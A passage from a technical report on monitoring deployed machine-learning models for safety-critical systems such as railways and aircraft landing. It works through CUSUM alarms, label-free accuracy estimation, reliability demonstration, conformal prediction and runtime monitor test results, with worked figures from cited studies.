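Suppose a monitor tracks how many defects a detector reports per kilometre, and x_t is the shortfall from the usual mean. The shortfalls on nine days are 0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9, 1.6, 0.4, 2.0, 1.2 and 1.4. With k = 0.5, the running sum is 0, 0, 0.8, 1.2, 2.3, 2.2, 3.7, 4.4 and 5.3. If the threshold h is 5, the sum triggers the alarm on the ninth day, although no single day was unusual enough to attract attention.

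A reference table from the statistics software company SAS gives the average number of observations before an alarm. For k = 0.5 and one observation a day, it works out as follows:

| Limit h | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a shift of 0.5 standard deviations | Days to detect a shift of 1 | Days to detect a shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 26.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 931 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
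| 6 | 2,553 | 51.3 | 12.4 | 4.7 |

Raising h from 4 to 6 reduces false alarms from one every 11 months to one every seven years. It also delays detection by four days if the shift is one standard deviation, and by 25 days if the shift is half that size. Four extra days is acceptable for track maintenance but would be far too long for a tunnel fire detector. A monitor without memory does much worse. If it raises an alarm on any day that falls more than three standard deviations short, it has a false alarm about every 740 days and takes 44 days on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

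According to the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), the best k is half the shift that the monitor should detect. Someone therefore has to decide how large a change matters before the monitor goes into use. In the SAS table, a chart with k = 0.25 and h = 8 detects a shift of half a standard deviation in 29 days, while one with k = 0.5 and h = 5 takes 38. The first chart takes a day longer to detect a shift of one standard deviation and has somewhat more false alarms.

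The time between false alarms varies widely around these averages, as simulations by the software vendor SigmaXL also show. A chart with an average of 931 days between false alarms still has roughly a one in three chance of raising one in its first year. The calculation also assumes that days are independent and that the normal mean and spread are known. Wet weather affects several days in a row, so a monitor tuned from the table will probably raise more false alarms in practice.

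The changes a CUSUM can detect depend on the data it tracks. A demand forecaster's errors become known every hour, so a CUSUM of those errors will detect concept shift as well as the other kinds of shift. If a CUSUM tracks reported defects instead, it cannot distinguish a change in the detector from a change in the track.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Most classifiers give each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If it stayed calibrated in use, its average confidence would equal its accuracy, and operators could measure degradation without knowing the correct answers.

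Developers can calibrate a model on the data they have, but the calibration often fails when the data change. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) found that, on a set of satellite images that had shifted from the training data, average confidence differed from true accuracy by about 13 percentage points, even after calibration on the original data.

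Their own method, Average Thresholded Confidence, depends less on the confidence values being accurate. It starts with labelled pictures from the original conditions. Suppose the model is wrong on 80 out of 1,000. The method finds the confidence level that 80 of the pictures fall below, say 0.71. These need not be the 80 that the model got wrong. If 150 out of 1,000 new pictures then fall below 0.71, the estimated accuracy is 85%. On the satellite images, the method's estimate was off by less than 3 percentage points.

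The method did much worse when the new pictures contained subtypes of objects absent from the training data. Its better variant's average error ranged from about 7 to 18 points across four image collections. The same could happen when a rail inspection system encounters an unfamiliar type of fastening, which is when its operators would most want a reliable estimate.

Garg and colleagues also analyse a simple artificial case in which a model relies partly on a misleading clue, as a crack detector might rely on the rust stains that often surround cracks. If the clue becomes less reliable and nothing else changes, the method estimates the lower accuracy correctly. If the genuine evidence changes too, the method can overestimate the accuracy. A user who has only unlabelled data can't tell which case applies.

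### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that estimating accuracy without labels has no general solution. Even someone who knows everything about the original data, including the correct answers, and everything about the new inputs cannot work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on those inputs unless their assumptions about the shift leave only one possible P(y | x). Every method that estimates accuracy without labels therefore depends on an assumption about the shift, whether or not its designers state it.

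An invented example shows why. A crude detector flags every picture with a dark line, and we assume that the presence of a line is all that a picture reveals. In 1,000 labelled pictures, 180 show a line and 90 of those are cracks. Another 10 cracks leave no visible line. The detector is wrong on 100 pictures, made up of 90 false alerts and 10 misses. A month later, 340 out of 1,000 unlabelled pictures show a line. At least three explanations fit:

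| What happened | Lines that are cracks | Lines that are not | Cracks with no line | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks became more common (label shift) | 270 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Lines of both sorts became more common (covariate shift) | 170 | 170 | 8 | 178 |
| Rain left dark streaks on sound rails (concept shift) | 90 | 250 | 10 | 260 |

The pictures are the same in all three rows, but the error rate is 10%, 18% or 26%. Someone could tell the explanations apart by checking the weather records or inspecting a few of the lines.

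Recent label-free methods work within this limit. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* proposes Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), which tracks how much models' predictions disagree instead of measuring the shift itself. The idea is that models that fit the training data equally well should agree on new inputs as long as the training data settle the answer. If they start to disagree, the answers are no longer reliable. D3M is proven to detect a harmful shift from a limited number of samples, under certain assumptions about how the distribution changes. No such guarantee holds in the maintenance example, because all the models learned the 3 mm rule and will keep agreeing.

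### What a few correct answers add

A small random audit would catch the rule change, which raises the detector's errors from 10 to 160 out of 10,000 pictures. Suppose the railway draws 300 pictures at random each month, has an expert judge them, and raises an alarm if the detector was wrong on two or more. The chance of a false alarm in any month under the old rule is 4%, and the chance of an alarm in the first month under the new rule is 95%. The audit works only if the expert applies the new rule and the sample includes pictures in which the detector reported nothing.

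Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few labels with many unlabelled inputs. A second model supplies provisional answers for the unlabelled inputs, and the labelled ones show how wrong those provisional answers are. In its simplest form, the estimate of the error rate is

$$\hat{R} = \tilde{R}_{\text{unlabelled}} + \left(R_{\text{labelled}} - \tilde{R}_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

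where R is the error rate judged by correct answers and R with a tilde is the error rate judged by the second model. Suppose the second model puts the detector's error at 6% on 10,000 unlabelled pictures. On 100 labelled pictures it puts the error at 5%, but the true figure is 9%. The second model is too lenient by 4 points, so the corrected estimate is 10%. On average this is right even if the second model is poor, which merely makes the estimate less precise.

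The monitor raises an alarm when the lowest plausible current error rate exceeds the highest plausible original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that it ever raises a false alarm, without assuming anything about the shift. They tested it on small photographs, adding more and more noise, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled pictures at each step. The error rate crossed the permitted level at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760. A monitor that used only the labelled pictures raised one at about step 800, and one that used no labels raised none during the test.

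The gain over labels alone is modest, about 40 steps in 800. It required 15 extra pictures per step, which are almost free, and a second model to judge them. The settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm at some point in the run, which many operators would find too high. A stricter limit would lengthen the delay.

The method is also slow to detect new failures in equipment with a long good record, because it tracks the average error since deployment. Suppose a detector has run for 1,000 days at a 5% error rate, which then jumps to 15%, and the tolerated increase is 2 percentage points. The average will take 250 days to pass 7%, even if every correct answer is known immediately. Zhang and colleagues aim to detect persistent degradation and note that other methods test the current error rate instead. An operator could also restart the average every few months.

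### When failures are rare

Suppose a model produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A monitor catches 95% of the wrong ones and flags 1% of the good ones. It raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so the probability that an alarm is correct is

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.9\%$$

In the earlier weld-free example of 10,000 pictures, the figure was 14% even though the monitor was less accurate, because one output in 100 was wrong. A camera model that processes 30 images a second produces a million outputs in just over nine hours. Over that time, the monitor would raise about 18 alarms a minute, far more than a control room could check.

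An output that triggers an alarm is still about 95 times as likely to be wrong as the average output. Whether this is useful depends on the response to the alarm. False alarms, even 10,000 of them, may not matter if the response is to take another picture or run a slower model, but they do matter if it is to stop a train.

For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,500 good outputs. If a second monitor had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first one's, and the system acted only when both raised an alarm, there would be about 100 false alarms and 90 correct ones. But the same conditions, such as glare on the lens, can cause errors in both. If the second monitor repeats 30% of the first one's false alarms, about 3,000 remain.

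### Showing that failures are very rare

A related problem arises when an operator wants to show that dangerous failures almost never happen. Suppose they occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ, this probability must be at most 5%, which requires

$$T \ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3.0}{\lambda}$$

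For a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, that means 3 × 10⁷ hours without a failure, which would take one machine 3,400 years or a fleet of 1,000 machines 3.4 years. A single failure during that time raises the requirement to 4.7 × 10⁷ hours. This rate is the upper limit of the second-highest safety integrity level in IEC 61508 for equipment that works continuously. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate statistically.

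The classic treatment of this limit is by Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They use Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief and update it with evidence. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that software which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

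A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To expect a median of 10⁹ hours before the next failure, an observer must first see 10⁹ hours without one. A strong prior belief in the system's reliability would shorten the observation needed, but most of the confidence would then come from that belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that anyone who wants a median of a million hours after a test of only 1,000 hours must more or less believe in that figure before the test begins.

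The same calculation applies to road vehicles. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, concludes that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence on deaths and injuries. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

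The calculation gives a best case. Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a safety mailing list, that it assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes. But learned models often change. A railway that runs 1,000 units continuously and retrains the model every month collects about 730,000 hours per version. Even with no failures, this supports a limit of only about four failures per million hours, some 40 times higher than 10⁻⁷ per hour. A reply in the same thread quotes the argument that the best-case calculation is useful because it exposes overoptimistic claims. A claim that fails even when all the evidence counts would also fail under more realistic assumptions.

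Engineers sometimes cite the 1993 paper for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they set one. The reliability an operator can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, but this leaves doubt about the simulator and the test oracle, the program that decides whether each result was right. For a learned model that inspects pictures, building a trustworthy oracle means finding the correct answers, which is the original problem.

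### How far prior evidence can go

Operators usually have some prior knowledge, and a family of methods called conservative Bayesian inference lets them use it without assuming more than they know. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the worst result consistent with them. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive such worst-case probabilities for software that must run without failure in the future.

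For example, suppose careful design justifies a 50% belief that a shutdown program has no dangerous fault, and the assessor claims to know nothing else. The program then handles 1,000 demands without failure. The probability of at least one failure in the next 1,000 is now at most 17%, whatever the failure rate would be if a fault exists. An observer with no prior knowledge would put it at about 50%. Even 17% is far higher than a railway would accept for a shutdown function.

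The method suits a simple safety program better than a learned model. An assessor cannot believe that a crack detector with 99% accuracy is free of faults, so they would have to make the claim about a narrower event, such as the system ordering a train to speed up over a reported crack.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes two extensions relevant to systems in use. The first applies the calculation to staged deployment, in which a small fleet runs first and grows as evidence of safe operation accumulates. The second uses evidence from an old software version for a new one, assuming the change was an improvement. This would help the railway that retrains every month, but the railway would also need evidence for that assumption, because retraining can make a model worse on some inputs while improving its average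 performance.

### Redundancy and physical knowledge

A second inspection method can show how many cracks the first one misses, even if nobody knows the true number. Suppose a camera and an ultrasonic system each find 900 cracks on the same track, and 810 of these are found by both. The camera has found 90% of the ultrasonic system's cracks. If the two systems miss cracks independently, the camera has also found 90% of all cracks, so there are 1,000 in total. Together the systems have found 990 and missed 10.

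The estimate fails badly if some cracks are hard for both systems to find. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 cracks are hard, and that each system finds all 800 easy ones and a random half of the hard ones, independently of the other. Each still finds 900, but they now have 850 in common. The same calculation gives a total of 953 cracks and suggests that only 3 remain unfound, when in fact 50 do. Littlewood and Strigini gave this kind of shared difficulty as one reason why separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. If one program fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail on it too. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, still finds clear evidence that using several versions is somewhat more reliable than using one. A camera and an ultrasonic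 probe should do better than two camera models because they depend on different physics, but a crack hidden under a joint may be hard for both.

Redundancy also lowers the reliability that must be demonstrated for each part. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed greater reliability, it had to add separate protection. Testing can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands after about 30,000 demands without failure, but a claim of one in a billion would take three billion failure-free demands.

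Physical knowledge can also rule out some answers, whatever the training data contained. If a reservoir receives 300 cubic metres of water in an hour and its stored volume falls by 100, then 400 cubic metres have left it. If a model estimates the outflow at 550, either the model or a meter is wrong. Cracks in rails do not heal, so if a detector reports a crack in March and none at the same spot in April, with no repair in between, one of the reports is wrong. These checks need no labels and still work when the inputs shift, but they catch only contradictions, so a detector that misses the crack in both months passes.

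## Controlled tests of monitors

In a laboratory, testers have the correct answer for every image, so they can count the failures a monitor catches, the failures it misses and the correct outputs it rejects. "Failure" again means a wrong output, but each test sets its own rule for what counts as wrong, and the results depend heavily on that rule.

The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues is the most complete recent test. In it, the three monitors described earlier run in series: one for the operational design domain (ODD), one for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs and one for out-of-model-scope (OMS) inputs.

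### One picture, three checks

An aircraft 1.2 nautical miles out, on a 3-degree descent path, 1 degree left of the centreline and rolled 4 degrees to the right is within the ODD's limits for those four values. If its pitch and yaw are also within limits, the ODD monitor passes the picture taken from it to the next check. If the roll were 12 degrees, 2 more than the limit, the monitor would reject the picture without using any of its pixels.

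The OOD monitor then checks whether brightness, saturation, entropy and edges fall within their normal ranges, which come from beta distributions (flexible curves for quantities with a lower and an upper limit). If the normal range for brightness were 0.31 to 0.64 (invented figures), our picture would pass at 0.50, but a picture at 0.70 would fail even if its other three values were normal.

After the detector draws a box around the runway, the OMS monitor reads the values in the network's last layer before the output. Suppose there are only two values, though a real network has more. In one group of correct training detections, the first value ranged from 2.1 to 3.4 and the second from −0.5 to 0.8. A new detection with values of 2.9 and 0.3 falls within both ranges, so the monitor accepts it. If the values are 2.9 and 1.6, the second is out of range, and the monitor rejects the image unless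 both values fall within another group's ranges. This check takes only a few comparisons, so it is fast enough to run during a landing.

### Measuring the benefit and the cost

Dario and colleagues use three measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. For a test with n images, they are:

$$\text{Safety gain} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs rejected}}{n}$$

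$$\text{Residual hazard} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{n}$$

$$\text{Availability cost} = \frac{\text{good outputs rejected}}{n}$$

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's own error rate. In the invented table of 10,000 pictures in the first part of this report, the safety gain is 0.8%, the residual hazard is 0.2% and the availability cost is 5.0%. All three have the same denominator, so they are easier to weigh against each other than recall and precision are.

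The original version, which is more general, scores every situation for safety and task progress, then compares the scores with and without the monitor. The tester has to write down what counts as safe before calculating anything. This matters because Guerin and colleagues found that the same monitor can look better or worse depending on how the tester sets up the evaluation.

### The runway results

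The detector is YOLOv5-n, a small version of a widely used object detector. Dario and colleagues trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each image. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it. The table below gives the results per 1,000 images, with the last column calculated from the others.

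| Monitors in use | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Good outputs rejected | Share of rejections that were wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 22% |
| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 | 21% |
| OMS | 40 | 162 | 66 | 38% |
| ODD and OOD | 74 | 127 | 275 | 21% |
| ODD and OMS | 74 | 127 | 203 | 27% |
| OOD and OMS | 71 | 131 | 202 | 26% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 24% |

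With all three monitors, the number of wrong outputs that passed unflagged fell from 202 to 105 per 1,000 images. The monitors also rejected 311 correct outputs per 1,000 images, leaving 487 for the aircraft to use. The figure of 202 is probably a little low, because the detector found 78.1% of the runways and, with one runway per image, must have been wrong on at least 219 images per 1,000.

The monitors cut unflagged errors by about half, but they rejected 408 of 1,000 images to do so. They removed 97 wrong outputs, whereas discarding 408 images at random would have removed about 82. Among the 592 images they accepted, the output was still wrong for 17.7%, compared with 20.2% of all 1,000. Dario and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from their figures.

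The OMS monitor did best, with an error rate among the images it rejected nearly twice the average for all images. Among images rejected by the ODD and OOD monitors, the error rate was barely above average. Dario and colleagues consider the three types complementary because their combined gains come close to the sum of the separate ones. This is weak evidence, since random rejection would show much the same pattern. Three independent monitors that rejected the same shares of images at random would together have caught about 86 of the 202 errors.

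The test is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, because the 159 good outputs it rejected were correct alarms if failure means operation outside the ODD. The OOD monitor's rejections are harder to justify. With the 1% limits described earlier, it should reject at most 40 normal images in 1,000, but it rejected 191. Images from outside the ODD do not explain the difference, because it also rejected 18% of the images that the ODD monitor had accepted. The most likely reason is that 22 runways are too few to show what the surroundings of 79 others look like.

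### Noise, fog and frosted glass

Dario and colleagues then damaged the same test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The ODD monitor could not detect the damage because the aircraft's recorded position and attitude stayed the same. Some of the results for the other two monitors are below, again per 1,000 images.

| Damage and level | Wrong outputs without a monitor | OOD: wrong outputs rejected | OOD: good outputs rejected | OMS: wrong outputs rejected | OMS: good outputs rejected |
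|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, low | 242 | 89 | 311 | 50 | 76 |
| Fog, high | 293 | 281 | 666 | 80 | 90 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 386 | 60 | 134 | 62 | 108 |
| Gaussian noise, low | 319 | 319 | 679 | 39 | 114 |
| Gaussian noise, high | 816 | 816 | 184 | 47 | 85 |

Gaussian noise is random speckle of the kind a faulty camera sensor can produce. At the lowest noise level, the OOD monitor rejected 998 images in 1,000, although the detector was still right on 681. The monitor rejected every image at the medium and high noise levels, at the highest level of brightness, and at the upper two levels of defocus blur. Rejecting every image is sensible when the detector is wrong on 816 in 1,000, but rejecting nearly every image at the lowest noise level effectively switches off a system that still works about two-thirds of the time.

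Dario and colleagues accept these rejections because such damage is rare. That seems right for a broken sensor. Fog is more common, but the runway finder's ODD excludes it, so an operator who keeps to the ODD would want to reject every foggy picture, even those the detector gets right.

Frosted blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass, had the opposite effect. At the medium level, the detector made nearly twice as many errors as on clean images. But the OOD monitor rejected 194 images in 1,000, almost the same as before, and let through 327 wrong outputs. The blur evidently barely changes the four properties the monitor measures.

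The OMS monitor generally did poorly on damaged images, and at the highest noise level it caught only 47 of 816 errors. Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor depends on the same network that the damage disturbs. Another likely reason is that it checks the internal values of detections, so it may have nothing to check when the detector finds no runway. The researchers recommend using the OOD monitor to remove obviously damaged images and leaving the finer decisions to the OMS monitor. They also conclude that all three types of monitor still reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

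### How close a box has to be

These figures depend on when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one of them}}$$

Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 40 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,200 pixels and together cover 4,800, so the IoU is 0.67. Most tests require 0.5 and would accept this box, but Dario and colleagues require 0.7 and count it as a failure. The stricter threshold makes sense because the landing system calculates the aircraft's position from the runway's position in the picture, so a misplaced box would make that calculation wrong.

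Lowering the limit to 0.5 would loosen the definition of failure. Fewer outputs would count as wrong, so the detector would look better without having changed. The ODD and OOD monitors would look worse, because they would reject the same images as before but some of those rejections would now count as availability cost instead of safety gain. The effect on the OMS monitor is harder to predict, because its boxes come from the detections that counted as correct during development.

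### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

The distinction between OOD and OMS comes from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022). Many researchers at the time scored monitors by how well they separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Guérin and colleagues objected that there is no clear boundary between the two. When they brightened a set of small photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%, and any of these steps could serve as the boundary. Wherever the boundary is drawn, a model can still classify an unfamiliar image correctly or a familiar one incorrectly.

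To measure how much this matters, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which they could do because they had put the test sets together themselves and knew which images were meant to be unfamiliar. They tested two networks on 27 unfamiliar sets, giving 54 cases. Some sets showed new kinds of object, some contained bright, blurred or pixelated pictures, and others contained adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes that make a network fail. Even with new kinds of object, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. With altered pictures and attacks, it missed more and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

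The figure of 7% probably understates the problem, because unfamiliar images made up a large part of these tests. Suppose a network is wrong on 630 of 10,000 familiar images and on every image of a new kind of object. If the test adds 10,000 images of new objects, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of all errors. If it adds only 100, which is closer to normal operation, the detector catches 14%.

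Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking changed with the definition of failure. The box method caught the largest share of wrong outputs but was not the best at catching unfamiliar images. They improved it slightly by leaving out the training images that the network misclassified (127 out of 50,000 in one case), since these stretch the boxes. Average recall rose from 75% to 77%, and precision stayed at about 68%. Dario and colleagues also build their boxes this way.

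The strongest argument for out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors comes from a group that includes three researchers from the runway test. An OOD monitor checks the input without relying on the network, so it still works when a damaged image disrupts the network. At the lowest noise level, the network gave 319 wrong outputs per 1,000 images. The OOD monitor caught all of them, while the out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor caught 39. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, add that a monitor may catch errors from one cause well and from another poorly, so a test should include every threat that a safety analysis considers likely. Guérin and colleagues also recommend keeping unfamiliar images in the tests.

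The disagreement is therefore mostly about scoring. Unfamiliarity is a useful warning sign and a good criterion for choosing test images, but a monitor that detects it perfectly can still miss most errors. Simple OOD monitors also detect only some kinds of unfamiliarity. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an overturned truck, a familiar object in an unusual position. An image of it could easily have normal brightness, saturation, entropy and edges.

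The labels OOD and OMS mean different things in different studies, which matters when comparing them. Guérin and colleagues use the terms for two ways of scoring the same monitor. Dario and colleagues use them for two kinds of monitor. In their scheme, an OOD monitor reads only the input, while an OMS monitor also reads the model's internal values and outputs. Many published "OOD detectors" read internal values, so Dario and colleagues would class them as OMS monitors.

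### A guaranteed margin for railway signals

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to a model's output and limits how often the result will still be wrong. Dario and colleagues class it as an OMS method, although in its basic form it corrects outputs and does not raise alarms. In *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) tested it on a detector of French railway signals. Some of them work for SNCF, the national railway, which could use such a detector to help drivers on secondary lines that lack in-cab signalling. The team labelled 3,414 images from 41 videos filmed from the front of trains.

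The method needs a set of calibration images with correct boxes. For each signal that the detector finds, the researchers measure how many pixels the predicted box would have to grow on its worst side to contain the true one. They sort these n distances and pick the one at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where α is the permitted failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Every later box grows by that distance on all sides. With 99 signals and an α of 10%, for example, they would pick the 90th distance. If it is 7 pixels, all boxes grow by 7 pixels on each side, and on average at least 90% of them will contain the whole signal. This holds for any detector, as long as the new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images.

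Andéol and colleagues set the allowed error rate, α, at 10%, and the enlarged boxes contained between 92% and nearly 100% of the signals, depending on the detector and the type of margin. But this guarantee covers only signals that the detector has found, and missed signals matter more to a train driver than small margins. The YOLOv5m detector needed the smallest margins partly because it reported few signals and placed those accurately.

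The researchers therefore also tried guarantees for the whole image, which count missed signals as failures. Two of the three ready-made detectors could not meet the 10% limit with any margin, because there is no box to enlarge if the detector finds nothing. The third, DiffusionDet, could meet it, but the size of the boxes depended on the definition of success:

| What the guarantee requires | Average enlargement of the boxes |
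|---|---|
| In 90% of images, boxes fully cover at least 75% of the signals | 9.8 times |
| Boxes fully cover 90% of the signals in an image, on average | 3.2 times |
| Boxes cover 90% of the signals' area, on average | 1.6 times |

Andéol and colleagues call the boxes produced under the strictest rule unusable in practice. The loosest rule gives boxes of a reasonable size, but they can leave out part of a signal, including the lamp that is lit.

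A failure rate of 10% is also far too high for reading signals, and lowering it takes more data. A follow-up paper, *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025), states that with n calibration images, the risk level α must be at least 1/(n+1) when the worst possible loss is 1. A guarantee of one failure in 10,000 therefore requires at least 9,999 calibration images, and the 2023 test used at most 1,914. The researchers already doubted in 2023 that conformal prediction alone could reach low enough risk levels.

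The follow-up extends the guarantee to cover which detections the system keeps, how far it enlarges their boxes and which labels it gives them. When the label is uncertain, the system can return several, such as "red or yellow" for a signal. A monitor could raise an alarm whenever it receives more than one label, which the fixed margin of the earlier method does not allow. The guarantee still assumes that images are independent and come from one distribution. Frames from a moving train are not independent, and a new line or season can change the distribution.

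### Monitors that learn from failures

The box method learns only from correct outputs. Developers can also train a monitor on examples of failure, and if they do not have enough, they can make some by damaging good images. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, did this for a model that reads speed-limit signs. They took 4,110 pictures of German signs, on which the model was 98% accurate, and added haze and blur at five levels each, one of which was zero. For haze, they mixed each pixel x with a fog colour C:

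$$x' = (1-\varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon\,C$$

The strength of the haze, ε, ranges from 0 for a clear picture to 1 for nothing but fog. The researchers kept it at or below 0.8 to avoid unrealistic pictures.

The 25 combinations of haze and blur gave 102,750 pictures. Vardal and colleagues measured the model's accuracy on each combination and chose two thresholds. Above 70% the car may drive normally, between 40% and 70% it has to slow down, and below 40% it must stop or hand over to a person. Fifteen combinations fell into the first class, seven into the second and three into the third. A second network, trained to sort pictures into these classes, was right 92% of the time.

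A monitor that always output "normal" would have been right 60% of the time, so the network learned something useful. However, the 92% figure is probably too high. The researchers shuffled the damaged pictures before dividing them into training and test sets, so most signs in the test set would also have appeared in training with a different amount of haze or blur. Dario and colleagues avoided this by keeping all the pictures of a runway in the same set. The labels also describe groups of pictures rather than individual ones, so in a group with 60% accuracy, the monitor's correct output is "slow down" even for a sign the model reads correctly.

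Vardal and colleagues point out that moving the thresholds would change which alarms count as false. They warn that people may ignore the monitor or turn it off if it gives too many false alarms. One remedy they suggest is to warn only after several risky pictures in a row.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used real pictures taken from cars. Their monitors predict whether an object detector will miss something from eight conditions, including weather, time of day, brightness and blur. They compared their own "fuzzy" monitor, which learns rules that a person can read, with three standard methods and one that decides at random. They scored each monitor twice. The first score counts any missed object as a failure, and the second counts only hazardous misses, defined as failing to detect a stopped car ahead. The results per 1,000 images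 were:

| Monitor | Any miss: failures caught | Any miss: good outputs rejected | Hazardous miss: failures caught | Hazardous miss: harmless outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 202 | 236 | 1.5 | 431 |
| Naive Bayes | 185 | 208 | 2.2 | 391 |
| Decision tree | 193 | 206 | 1.1 | 396 |
| Neural network | 33 | 50 | 4.8 | 769 |
| Fuzzy | 18 | 14 | 0 | 32 |

If any missed object is a failure, naive Bayes and the decision tree do no better than chance. The neural network appears to reject few images under this definition, but under the other it catches more hazardous misses than any other monitor and rejects more than three-quarters of all images. The fuzzy monitor caught no hazardous misses, although it reduced availability much less than the others did. Salvi and colleagues nonetheless conclude that it reduces hazards about as well as the others.

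None of these differences is very reliable. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor, but when any miss counts, the sums range from 0.40 to 0.47. Hazardous misses make up at most about half a percent of some 2,600 images, so comparing monitors on them depends on about a dozen images. The definition of hazardous is also cautious, because the test counts a single miss. In the driving system that the researchers describe, the car loses track of an object only after nine misses in a row and crashes after five more, which takes 1.4 seconds at ten images a second.

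### What a laboratory leaves out

Dario and colleagues score each image independently, so their results do not show whether the 408 rejections per 1,000 would be scattered or clustered in a series of images. An aircraft could probably fill short gaps using its earlier position estimates and motion sensors. But if the same number of rejections included every image in the last half mile, the system would be useless.

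The mix of test images is also artificial. Testers choose how many pictures have fog or noise, and wrong outputs are usually far more common in tests than in service, so most alarms in service would be false. The damage to the images is simplified too. For example, Vardal and colleagues spread haze evenly over each picture, whereas real fog is thicker in the distance. The runway test used only synthetic images because its detector had been trained on them, although the source of the images also contains real footage. Tests also cannot include threats that nobody has thought of.

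Most studies also don't examine what happens after the monitor rejects an output. According to Ferreira and colleagues, there is much less research on how the system should recover than on detecting unsafe outputs. In the runway test, a correct rejection counts as a safety gain whatever the aircraft does next. But the crew might have to break off the landing and try again, which has its own risks. By contrast, if a monitor rejects a picture of railway track, a train may only have to film the same place again the next day.

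All of these experiments used models that classify images or find objects in them. They provide little evidence about demand forecasters, pump controllers or language models that advise control-room staff. Errors in those systems are not defined by how much bounding boxes overlap.

A test result applies only to the model used in the test. Retraining changes which inputs the model gets wrong, as well as the internal values that a box monitor depends on. A railway that retrains its crack detector every month would therefore have to rebuild and retest its OMS monitor every month, but it could keep its ODD monitor unchanged as long as the operating conditions stayed the same.

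## Safeguards that check actions against fixed limits

The monitors in the runway test were meant to tell right outputs from wrong ones, but they also rejected hundreds of good images. Control engineers often avoid that judgement by checking only whether an action the AI proposes would take the machine past a physical limit, such as a distance, a speed or the rating of a cable. In this section, "failure" means going past such a limit. Because this definition is hazard-based, an AI can be wrong many times a day without a failure.

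### A trusted fallback behind an untrusted controller

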